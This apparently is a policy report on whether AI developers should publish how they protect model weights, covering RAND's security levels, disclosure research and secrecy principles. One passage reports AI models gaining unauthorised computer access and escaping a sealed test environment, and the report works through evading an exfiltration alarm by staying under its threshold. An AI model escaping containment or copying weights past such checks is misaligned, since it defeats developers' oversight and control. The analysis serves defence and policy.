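# Publishing How AI Model Weights Are Protected: Attackers, Redaction and Confidential Reporting

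## Model weights, the people who would steal them, and what can be said about their protection

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the architecture, which specifies how those numbers combine, they make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without its developer. The companies that train the most capable models, usually called frontier models, therefore guard their weights, and legislators have begun to ask how they do so. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws under which large developers publish a description of how they protect their weights and may first redact it, or remove passages. A European Union code of practice has developers send their description to a regulator.

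People who want to steal a company's model weights can read anything it publishes about how it protects them. Some people conclude that publishing this information helps attackers more than it helps anyone else. This report calls this the roadmap argument. Others answer that outsiders have little reason to trust protection they aren't allowed to examine.

### What a stolen copy is worth

Training a frontier model takes scarce chips, a great deal of data and proprietary know-how. Running one takes far less. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture.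 Developers find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because many employees have to know it and a single engineer can memorise it. Nobody can recall a leaked copy. RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, and pointed to models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal list of motives, Banerjee points out that selling access to a stolen model is a poor business, because the original developer has more chips and can undercut the price. A rival would also learn little from the weights about how to train the next model, although an intruder who reached them has probably taken research secrets too. Banerjee finds other motives more convincing. A thief can train away the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. A state that is behind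 in AI can steal an unreleased model and use it for AI research, which might let the state catch up. There may be buyers at $100 million or more, though Banerjee doubts it, and a few ideologues might post the weights online.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects stealing model weights to become more tempting. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), attributes this partly to the company's stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation (training another model on the outputs of the original). These make it harder to get the model's abilities without safeguards, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

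Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, put a limit on all this. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and looking back to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap varies. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

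So someone who steals a model on the day of its release has roughly three months before anyone can download a comparable one for free. After that, the stolen copy has lost most of its resale value and much of its strategic value. Banerjee makes the same point about price.

The three months are a rough guide, and they probably understate the value of the theft that matters most. Raschka counts only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic had an internal model that it did not intend to release. If a developer keeps a model in-house for four months before launch, a thief who takes it at the start has seven months. The lag can also be longer for one dangerous skill than for the overall score. Most of the storage systems and approval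 procedures that guard the current weights will also guard the next model's, so a description of them can stay useful to a thief long after any particular copy of the weights is out of date.

### Who might try

Criminals are the most numerous potential attackers, and many of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. Insiders have an advantage over outsiders because some of them need access to the weights for their work. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many things but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

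The security community worries most about states. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an implied FBI figure of more than 175,000 hackers working for China. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so any count of known cases is too low. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said hacking is one of several ways China's leadership acquires American technology, along with buying data from brokers and intercepting it in transit. AI companies have responded by recruiting from the intelligence services, as Constantin (2026) reported in November in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

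AI models are the newest candidates for stealing weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists two risks besides ordinary theft: the company's own models hacking their way out of its systems, and attackers using its models, or other companies', against it. The post followed incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards for testing, gained unauthorised access to real computers. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a misconfiguration had given the models internet access, so they did not have to break out. That same summer, OpenAI's models used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment, which is closer to what a model would need to do to copy itself.

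### RAND's classes and levels

Most discussions of weight security borrow their vocabulary from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists, and listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to reach the weights or get closer to them. These range from guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software to bribery, planted job candidates, armed break-ins and military takeover. The list also includes distillation, although it doesn't require access to the original file.

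The report then sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skill behind them. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes a range from opportunistic criminals after money to highly resourced operations by nation-states. OC3 includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. There is no separate class for AI agents, so an agent would have to be classified by what it can do.

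Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes, so a company at SL3 has the security needed against OC3. The researchers had experts rate how feasible each attack vector is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with ordinary security. They assigned measures against each vector to the lowest level for whose class experts rated the attack above 1. Experts rated eight of the 38 vectors 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that wants to stop only criminals and ordinary insiders can leave out the measures against those eight.

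The scores are rounded expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. SL4 and SL5 are therefore less well supported than the levels below them. RAND has since extended the scheme to algorithmic insights (the research secrets behind a model), with 44 attack vectors.

Anyone can download RAND's report for free, including the attack vectors and the recommended measures. The report accepts that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share, but argues that policymakers still need a common understanding of what a company's measures achieve. Its openness also sets a baseline for the roadmap argument, because a thief can already read what a well-defended AI company ought to be doing. A particular company's statement can help that thief only if it contains information the thief could not have learned as easily elsewhere.

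In early December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the account of two unnamed people, who put both companies at or just below SL3. Security at that level can keep out crime syndicates but not skilled hackers working for a government.

Two on-the-record statements support the anonymous sourcing, which would be weak evidence by itself. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither is fully at SL3. According to the commentary on its risk report, Anthropic aims its protections at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated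 insiders and states using novel chains of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), and says that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them. That exclusion of insiders may partly explain why "just below" SL3 is the right description, since RAND puts disgruntled employees in OC3.

Rosen lists steps that stronger protection would require, including cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can access. Such steps could slow the development of new models.

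### Five levels of detail

Statements about security range from "We protect our weights" to "here is the alarm threshold on our storage cluster", and people can't usefully argue about publishing "how weights are protected" until they specify which kind they mean. The table sorts statements by how specific they are, using example sentences from an invented developer, Fernhollow. These levels of detail are separate from RAND's security levels, so a company at SL2 could publish at level of detail 5 and a company at SL5 could publish nothing.

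| Level of detail | What the statement specifies | Fernhollow's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which attackers the company defends against | "Our security is meant to stop criminal groups and lone employees; it is not meant to stop a foreign intelligence service." |
| 2 | The aims of the controls | "No single person can copy the weights, and we detect attempts to move them out of our network." |
| 3 | Named controls | "Two employees must approve any access to the weights, staff log in with hardware keys, and we limit outbound traffic from the servers that hold them." |
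| 4 | Configuration and location | "The weights sit in cluster B at our Ohio site, where an alarm sounds if more than 200 gigabytes leave in a day." |
| 5 | Known gaps and test results | "In March our hired testers got 60 gigabytes out through the backup service, which the alarm does not yet cover." |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters more than it may appear. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and their size is one of the defender's few natural advantages, because moving that much data tends to be noticed. A thief already inside the network who has read Fernhollow's level 4 sentence can work out that copying just under 200 gigabytes a day will get a two-terabyte file out unnoticed in a little over ten days. With only the level 3 sentence, the thief knows that some limit exists but has to find it by trial, with a fair chance of setting off the alarm.

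Real statements fall into the same levels, and one document often contains statements at several of them. Anthropic's list of attackers in and out of scope is level 1. Its August post on security reaches level 3, for instance where the company says its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default.

The scale measures how specific a statement is, which is only loosely related to how much harm it could do. Fernhollow's level 1 sentence is as general as a security statement gets, yet a foreign intelligence service would learn from it that the company does not expect to keep the service out. The hardware keys mentioned at level 3 are a more specific detail, but anyone would expect the company to use them.

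### Who gets to read it

Fernhollow could address its statement to the public, a regulator or an independent auditor. The public includes customers, researchers, journalists, rival companies and thieves, and anything published is available to all of them. A regulator can take a confidential filing, but because it is a public authority, it can keep the filing confidential only if a public-records exemption lets it refuse freedom-of-information requests. An independent auditor, which is an outside firm or institute, can inspect the company's systems under a duty of secrecy and tell other people what it concluded without revealing what it saw.

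Two designs for the rules follow from this. Under detailed public disclosure, Fernhollow publishes its statement down to the named controls of level 3, and further where it safely can. Under regulator-only reporting, it files the whole statement with an authority, including the parts about the Ohio cluster and the backup service, and the public learns little except that a filing exists. An auditor can work alongside either design. Hardly anybody would want Fernhollow to publish the sentence about the backup service before it has closed the gap, and publishing the level 2 sentence would probably do it no harm. The choice between the designs depends on whether the named controls in between should be public, and on whether anyone besides the company and an official ever gets to check the rest.

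## The argument that published defences guide attackers, premise by premise

The roadmap argument takes one sentence to state, but it depends on four claims that call for different kinds of evidence:

1. Attackers read the documents in which companies describe their security.
2. They learn something from those documents that they could not have learned as cheaply elsewhere.
3. What they learn helps them more than publication helps defenders.
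4. There is another way to get the benefits of publication, such as telling a regulator in confidence.

Publication doesn't weaken security if attackers don't read the documents or learn nothing new from them. If they do learn something but defenders gain more, publication is still worthwhile. Evidence about attackers can't show whether a regulator can stand in for the public, because that depends on institutions.

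The answers also depend on how much detail is published. Someone could reasonably accept all four premises for Fernhollow's sentence about the gap in its backup service but reject most of them for its sentence about hardware keys.

### Do attackers read company documents?

Attackers probably read published defences, since reading a public document takes little effort and an intelligence service that employs thousands of hackers can spare one to do it. Evidence that attackers act on what they read is much harder to find.

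The closest thing to a test comes from accounting research. In *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches*, Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018) asked whether American companies that mention trade secrets in their annual reports suffer more data theft afterwards. Listed companies file these reports, called 10-Ks, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and anyone can read them. A company that mentions trade secrets in its 10-K reveals that it has some, but not what they are.

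Companies that mentioned trade secrets in their annual reports had, on average, about a 30% higher chance of a breach. The American Accounting Association's press release on the research, *Firms that refer in annual reports to their trade secrets* (2018), gives a sample of 39,992 annual reports from 2006 to 2014, of which 12,542 mentioned trade secrets. The researchers matched the reports with 591 breaches that became public in the following years. The reports came from 7,462 companies, and 318 of those companies accounted for all the breaches (Diepenbrock, *Disclosing trade secrets increases risk of cyberattack, study finds*, 2018).

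The 30% increase is relative to a low average risk of about 15 in 1,000 per year (591 breaches in almost 40,000 reports). If the 30% applies to the raw rate, mentioning trade secrets is associated with an increase from roughly 14 in 1,000 to roughly 18.

The harder problem is establishing whether disclosure causes attacks. A company with a valuable formula has a reason to mention it to investors, and hackers have a reason to want it whether or not they have read the annual report. Expecting attacks may also change how a company writes its report. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Innovation in the Age of Cyber Threats* (2020) describes another study that relies on this link. It counted cybersecurity terms in 10-Ks to measure each company's exposure, and found that the count predicted breaches. On that reading, the wording reflects the danger rather than creating it.

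Ettredge and colleagues knew about the problem and tried three remedies:

- They compared each company with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences such as industry or fame.
- They matched companies that mentioned secrets with similar companies that didn't.
- They used an instrumental variable, meaning an outside influence on whether a company mentions secrets that should have no other connection to breaches.

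The result survived all three, so it is better than a bare correlation, but I would still not rely on it heavily. A company may start mentioning trade secrets in the year it first has something worth stealing. Comparing the company with its own past would then produce the same pattern even if no hacker had read the report. A good instrument would deal with this, but nobody can prove from the data alone that an instrument has no other link to the outcome.

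The breaches also varied in kind. According to the American Accounting Association, manufacturers filed about 56.5% of the reports that mentioned trade secrets but suffered only about 20% of the breaches, while finance, insurance and real estate companies suffered about 33%. The researchers counted thefts of customer data, such as the payment card details taken from the retailer Target in 2013, so many of the thieves were probably not after a formula or a process. Including such breaches usually makes a real effect harder to detect, so it doesn't explain away the 30% figure, but we can learn little from that figure about the theft of one closely guarded file.

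The effect, if real, was strongest among younger companies, companies with fewer employees and companies in more competitive industries, which describes several AI developers fairly well. But hackers would have learned from the annual reports that there was something to steal. Hackers already know that OpenAI and Anthropic have model weights worth stealing, so they would learn little about that from a frontier AI framework.

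To separate the effect of trade secrets from the effect of security, the researchers also counted words in the 10-Ks that suggested cyber defence, such as "risk control", and words that suggested vulnerability, such as "security breach". Companies that used more vulnerability wording tended to have more breaches later. The results for defence wording were mixed, so across almost 40,000 annual reports, companies that wrote more about their defences were not clearly breached more often. This wording is very general, at about level 2 on the scale of detail, and the result is not evidence about more specific disclosures.

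Premise 1 is therefore safe to grant, though more because reading is cheap than because of the 30%.

### Would they learn anything they couldn't learn elsewhere?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies took maps, images and databases off their websites in case terrorists used them. Two federal agencies that produce maps asked RAND to assess how dangerous the material was. The resulting report, *Mapping the Risks* (2004), is still one of the most careful attempts to measure how much published information adds to what attackers can already find elsewhere. Its method is more applicable to security documents than its numbers are.

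The team searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked out 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details about places such as power stations, dams and chemical plants. Then it assessed them in stages:

| Stage | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked potentially relevant to mapping specialists, before anyone considered what attackers need | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker, according to targeting specialists | 36 | 5.7% |
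| Potentially useful and also hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Critical, meaning that an attack could not go ahead without it | 0 | 0% |

The targeting specialists had worked through a series of imagined attacks and knew what each would require. To judge whether information was available elsewhere, the team looked at commercial maps, trade journals, state and local databases, hobbyists' websites and what a visitor could see from the road. For example, the team rated the significance of the federal inventory of toxic chemical releases very low. The inventory contains facts about a plant that an attacker might find useful but would not need, no attacker would choose it first for planning an attack, and many other sources carry the same facts.

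The number fell from 493 to 36 because the second group knew what attackers need. The first group, specialists who understood the data but not the attackers, saw possible danger in more than three quarters of it. Something similar could easily happen when a company's lawyers decide what to redact. RAND also identified 39 datasets that agencies had withdrawn from public view since the attacks. Only four, the same four as in the table, were rated medium or higher.

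These figures are only one expert team's rankings, and passwords kept the team from examining two of the four datasets it rated highest. The team also warned that an attacker might combine harmless-looking pieces into something more valuable, but it did not study that possibility. This is more worrying now that an AI model can do much of the collecting and combining.

RAND's figure of less than 1% comes from a study mostly of maps, so it doesn't show how much of what AI developers publish about security could help a thief. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a short summary of the same work, distinguishes between choosing a target and planning an attack. Information for choosing a target is abundant, but planning requires details of the layout, weak points and current security practices, which are scarce because people don't normally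 publish them. RAND singled out the internal layout of equipment and details of the security perimeter as material that officials should look at more closely. The passage on current security practices in a frontier AI framework is information of this scarce kind.

Another reason for caution is that RAND's reassurance rested partly on attackers' freedom to change targets or methods. A terrorist who can't find the plans of one building can choose another, or use a bigger bomb, so withholding the plans achieves little. Someone who wants the weights of a particular unreleased model has to steal them from one company, and can't view the storage cluster from a public road as they could a dam. Both differences make a published description of the defences more useful to an attacker than a map of a dam.

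RAND's two tests, whether the information is useful and whether it is available elsewhere, still work well on Fernhollow's sentences. The sentence naming three controls at level 3 is useful to a thief, but an experienced thief would expect all three at a company of this kind, if only from reading RAND's list of measures. Turning that strong guess into a certainty helps the thief a little.

The same facts also leak in other ways. A job advertisement for an engineer to run a particular security product reveals that the company uses it, and so does a conference talk or a conversation with someone who has just left the company. A thief who can bribe an employee will learn far more than any framework contains.

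Level 3 can give away more through what is missing. Suppose every other developer lists hardware keys and Fernhollow doesn't. A thief comparing the documents may guess that Fernhollow's staff still log in with passwords and texted codes, and target those logins first. Laws that require all large developers to publish on the same subjects make such comparisons easier. The guess may be wrong, since a company can leave out a control it has, but checking it takes the thief little effort.

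The answer changes at level 4, because premise 2 is true of the sentences at levels 4 and 5. The level 4 sentence gives the alarm threshold, which is very useful to a thief, who could otherwise get it only from an insider, from internal documents or by trial and error. The level 5 sentence describes the gap in the backup service, which is even more useful and just as hard to find elsewhere.

Level 1 is harder to classify. Fernhollow's admission would interest a foreign intelligence service but hardly surprise it, given the press reports about OpenAI and Anthropic.

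### What attackers did in autumn 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in autumn 2026 that AI-assisted attacks were faster but not novel. Attackers who use familiar methods against many companies have little need for any one company's description of its defences. This is some evidence against premise 2 for ordinary criminals, but it is weaker evidence about a state prepared to spend a year on one target.

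The most relevant case is a break-in at Anthropic. Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for ways into the company, and the agents found some in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that they got in through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

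Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious this was. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its monitoring detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. Anthropic also said that the agents did not reach source code, customers' conversations or model weights. According to Chowdhary, Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

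Neither account mentions a published document, but nobody has named the software suppliers or the flaws, so we can't rule out that something Anthropic had published helped the agents get in. The flaws were in other companies' products, though, so a description of how Anthropic guards its weights would be unlikely to reveal them. If a public page did help, I would guess it was something ordinary, like a list of suppliers. Europa Press reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, said connecting outside applications to company systems is already an enormous problem for everyone. An attacker can therefore assume that any large company has this weakness without reading anything the company has published.

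The case also bears on premise 2. Agents that can read a company's internal messages and meeting transcripts may find more there about its security than the company would ever publish. An intruder with that access would probably learn little more from the published framework.

This break-in is limited evidence, because the agents got into business systems but did not get the weights. To steal the weights, they would still have had to move from those systems to the storage cluster and copy terabytes of data without setting off an alarm. The details at levels 4 and 5 would matter most at that stage. The break-in suggests that attackers can get into business systems without a published account of the defences, but it doesn't show how much one would help them after that.

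### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Nobody appears to have measured what happens to a company after it publishes a description of its security controls. Researchers have measured the effects of a related practice, publishing software flaws. Security specialists have argued about that practice for decades. Publishing a flaw warns the software's users and pressures its maker to fix it, but it also shows attackers what to target.

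Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, set out the two effects in a small model. Suppose attackers make *k* attempts on machines chosen at random. A share *n* of the machines has the flaw, and a share *θ* of users has installed the patch, which is the maker's repair. The expected number of successful attacks is then

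*k* × *n* × (1 − *θ*).

If attackers make 1,000 attempts to exploit a flaw found on 10% of machines, and 60% of those machines have been patched, 40 attempts succeed. Publication raises the number of attempts, because more attackers know about the flaw and exploit code becomes easier to get. It also leads users to protect themselves, which lowers the share of attempts that succeed. Theory alone doesn't predict which effect is larger, so the researchers examined data.

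The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit them on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. The counts covered nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws.

The estimates show attacks increasing when a flaw becomes public, but by different amounts. A simple before-and-after comparison gave 0.74 more attacks per machine per day after publication, while a regression that allowed for lasting differences between the flaws gave about 0.11. The effect of a patch is even less certain, because the estimates differ on whether it reduces or increases attacks. In the simple comparison, releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day, while in the regression it increased them by 0.17. In a third model, which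 accounted for the time since publication, patches reduced attacks by about 31 per machine per day. That figure can't be taken literally, because the honeypots recorded well under one attack a day on average for each kind of flaw.

On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, and 16 days after one became public with a patch. The researchers concluded that patches give attackers new information and help them build their tools faster. So even a patch can guide attackers while some users haven't installed it.

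Arora and colleagues acknowledge that honeypots catch attackers who try many machines but can't show targeted attacks on a particular organisation or attacks by its own employees. Targeted and insider attacks matter most for model weights.

A later study had better data because it drew on real companies' systems. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately to the software maker or to security companies. Mitra and Ransbotham wrote on a London School of Economics blog that their data consisted of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 companies. After immediate public disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the companies. The total number of attacks did not change, but they came earlier in the flaw's life.

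Delaying an attack by a few months matters for model weights because a stolen copy loses its value so quickly, though it might not matter much for many other victims. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that immediate disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people reported many flaws at once. They suggest that attackers may choose moments when security staff are stretched.

These findings support the roadmap argument for published flaws but much less for published controls, because a reader can do different things with a flaw than with a control.

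A flaw is an opening. Anyone who knows about it and has the skill can go through it until somebody closes it. With ordinary software there is at least something on the other side of the scale, since thousands of other users learn that they need to protect themselves. Fernhollow's gap in its backup service doesn't have this advantage. In terms of the model, there is one machine with the flaw, its owner already knows, and the share of users who are protected stays at zero until Fernhollow fixes the problem. Publishing the gap would inform attackers and warn nobody. The main benefit would be to embarrass Fernhollow into fixing it faster, and a regulator with the power to give orders might manage that in private. (If the gap were in a product that other companies also use, they would need a warning, but the maker of the product is the right first person to tell.)

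A thief who reads that two employees must approve any access to the weights learns to plan for deceiving or recruiting two people. That helps somewhat with planning, but it also shows the thief an obstacle, which may be a reason to try another company. The control still works after the thief has read about it, so it meets the standard for a good defence set by Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography. Publishing the control also lets other developers copy it and lets outside experts point out flaws, for example that two approvals mean little if both employees report to the same manager.

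So premise 3 holds for level 5, but the case for it at level 3 is weak. Level 4 is closer to level 5 than its place on the scale suggests, because knowing the alarm threshold helps an attacker almost as much as knowing about a gap in the defences.

Both studies of flaws are old, and the attackers in them did not have today's AI models. It would be useful to know how far the 40 days and the 16 days have shrunk. We can't tell from Cathedral's 12 hours, because nobody has disclosed whether its agents used flaws that were already public or found new ones.

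We have better evidence about what AI does with minor flaws. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on vulnerability research. The model could chain several low-severity bugs, of the kind that usually sit in a backlog, into one serious exploit. Other frontier models found many of the same bugs but tended to stop before combining them.

This makes publishing at level 5 more dangerous than it used to be, even for gaps that look trivial. A company has to consider all the gaps in its test results together, because it might judge each of ten gaps harmless to reveal and still publish a set that an attacker could combine to break in.

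### How the SEC answered the same objection

The SEC faced this argument when it wrote cybersecurity disclosure rules for America's listed companies. In March 2022 it proposed that they report serious cyber incidents promptly and describe their cybersecurity every year, so that investors could judge the risk. It received more than 150 comment letters, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. Some commenters argued that the disclosures would give attackers a roadmap. The SEC adopted a final rule in July 2023 that kept both requirements, but with less detail in each.

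The proposed rule would have required the annual description to cover companies' cybersecurity policies and procedures, with specific details. The final rule requires companies to describe their "processes" in enough detail for a reasonable investor to understand them. The National Law Review attributes the change to commenters who argued that attackers could exploit the details. Gerding (2023), the SEC official in charge of company filings, also gives that reason in his statement *Cybersecurity Disclosure*, but adds that companies differ and that not all of them need formal policies. According to Cooley PubCo (2023), companies must still describe how they identify and manage serious cyber risks, what part their managers play and how their boards oversee those risks. That is roughly level 2, with some information about who is in charge.

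A company must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and impact, but it need not include technical information about the company's planned response, systems or potential vulnerabilities in enough detail to impede the response. Gerding explains this as a balance between disclosure and the risk of giving attackers "a road map". The SEC also dropped a requirement to report whether the company had finished repairing the damage, as JD Supra notes. That was sensible, because a company that truthfully answered "not yet" would be telling attackers that it was still vulnerable. Companies can also delay a report if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would put national security or public safety at substantial risk.

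The SEC therefore treated the roadmap argument as a reason to publish less detail, but not as a reason to publish nothing. That position fits the evidence on flaws and controls fairly well at the two ends of the scale, but is less useful for cases in between. Gerding mentions no attack that began with a company's filing, so the decision to leave out policies and procedures seems to have rested on a plausible worry.

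The SEC was also writing for investors, who can decide whether to buy shares in a bank without knowing how its staff log in. People who want to know whether a foreign government could steal a dangerous AI model may need more detail than shareholders do. The details that the SEC cut from its proposal stayed with the companies instead of going into a confidential filing, so the rule doesn't show whether a regulator could have made good use of them.

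## When secrecy protects weights and when openness does

The SEC cut technical detail from its rule because of a plausible worry about hackers. Cryptographers, lawyers and economists have more systematic ways of deciding which facts about a defence to keep secret. Researchers studying decoy computers and car trackers have also measured what attackers do once they know a defence exists.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

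Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography, holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the secret number it uses to scramble messages. Because the scrambling method doesn't need to be secret, experts can study it in public, and users can trust it more if years of attempts to break it have failed.

*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than methods. First, people can use different keys in different places and at different times, so losing one does limited damage, whereas changing a method is hard. Second, if a computer generates the key at random, the defender can calculate how much work it would take to guess it. A 256-bit key, for example, has about 10^77 possible values. Nobody can calculate how long an enemy would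 need to guess a method.

The principle tells designers which secrets they can safely depend on. It doesn't require a company to publish its defences, though people often shorten it to "no security through obscurity" and conclude that it does. Fernhollow could follow it fully by building defences that work even against a thief who knows all about them, without publishing those defences. CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, similarly argues that security that depends mainly on one secret is brittle, because it fails when the secret gets out, but that it is still reasonable to make an attacker work harder and to improve the odds of noticing an attack.

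The principle is harder to apply to an organisation than to a cipher, because much of what protects an organisation can't be reduced to a key. Princeton CITP gives the example of a troopship crossing an ocean. A navy can't encrypt the ship, so it has to hide the route. Fernhollow has a similar problem with its Ohio site, because it can't move a data centre when someone reveals the address.

The alarm threshold on Fernhollow's storage cluster is somewhere in between. It is easy to change, like a key, but much easier to guess, or at least to stay under. A thief who knows the threshold needs little more than ten days to copy two terabytes of weights. One who doesn't know it could copy 20 gigabytes a day to be safe, which would take 100 days. Keeping the threshold secret therefore gives Fernhollow about 90 more days to notice the thief by some other means. The extra time is useful, but Fernhollow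 shouldn't rely on it.

### Swire's model

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, set out to reconcile the cryptographers' slogan with a military one, "loose lips sink ships". Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases, shown here with examples from weight security:

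| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: staff log in with more than a password | Open source: the design of an encryption method, which outside experts can test |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the alarm threshold on one company's cluster | Information sharing: a flaw in a backup product that several developers use |

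In the information-sharing case, it is sensible to tell only the people who need to know about the flaw, at least until they have fixed it.

To judge how much a disclosure would help attackers, Swire looks at what they could find out by attacking. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), breaks this down into how often they can attack, how much they learn from each attempt and whether they tell other attackers. The draft's main example is a pit covered with leaves, which works well on the first trespasser. Once somebody has fallen in and told a friend, the owner has to dig a new pit somewhere else.

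Much of computer security has to withstand repeated attacks that take little effort. Swire mentions that the American military counted more than 10,000 attacks on its computers a month. Secrecy is even weaker for software that anyone can buy. Suppose a program has twelve ways in, and eleven of them make it freeze for good. This would stop most people who have a single copy, but a hacker with many copies can try all twelve.

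By contrast, a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera without learning that it was there, so a second visit is no easier than the first. In a comment on the blog of Adam Shostack, a security specialist, Swire accepted that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attempt, but thought surveillance was the one clear case for secrecy.

Dave Aitel, who ran a company that made hacking tools, objected that attackers can run any program as often as they need to. Swire replied that they can't always do so when the program runs on somebody else's machine (quoted in Aitel 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*).

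Weight theft includes both situations. Attackers constantly probe a company's outer systems, such as login pages, email accounts and business software, and lose almost nothing when a probe fails. Secrecy does little to protect these systems, and even less against AI agents that can try thousands of things overnight. An intruder near the storage cluster gets few attempts, and each may set off an alarm, after which the company can remove the intruder and change its access controls. A spy agency is also unlikely to share what it learns from an attempt with other attackers. Attacks on the inner defences are therefore close to Swire's military case, where hiding details works well.

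Other defenders also gain less from learning about these inner defences than from learning about ordinary software. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when a defence has many users and there is no way to inform them without also informing attackers. Only a few companies hold frontier weights, and their security chiefs can contact each other directly. Customers and the public, whom this argument doesn't cover, may want the information for other reasons.

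Secrecy about the inner defences is less effective than it first appears, for two reasons. The first is that insiders can learn a lot without attacking anything, because they see the alarms and procedures at work. The second is that a thief who knows which commercial products guard the cluster can buy them, build a copy of the defences and practise on it before attacking Fernhollow's real cluster. The second reason favours saying "we monitor outbound traffic" without naming the product and version, even though a product name looks like a trivial detail.

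Swire also argues that openness can improve defences over time, because outsiders find weaknesses and the owner has to fix them. The 2001 draft argues that government agencies and companies with market power tend to hide more than is good for society. A developer deciding what to withhold is in a similar position, because the same facts would often both help a thief and embarrass the developer.

### Eight controls from the EU code

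Appendix 4 of the security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) lists the measures that signatories commit to in order to meet their Security Goal. The list is convenient for trying out Swire's first question. For each of eight controls, the table gives a judgement of how much a thief would gain from knowing that a company has the control, how the company has set it up, and where the gaps are.

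| Control | That the company has it | Its settings or contents | Its gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of every device and place that stores the weights | No help | A lot: the entries are a list of targets | A lot: an unlisted copy is probably the least guarded |
| Encryption of stored weights | No help | Hardly any, unless the thief gets the key | A lot: a server where the weights sit unencrypted |
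| Confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the weights while they are in use | Little | Some: the hardware model shows which known flaws to try | A lot: jobs that run on ordinary hardware |
| Output rate limits on software that can reach the weights | Little | A lot: the limit shows how slowly to go | A lot: an interface without a limit |
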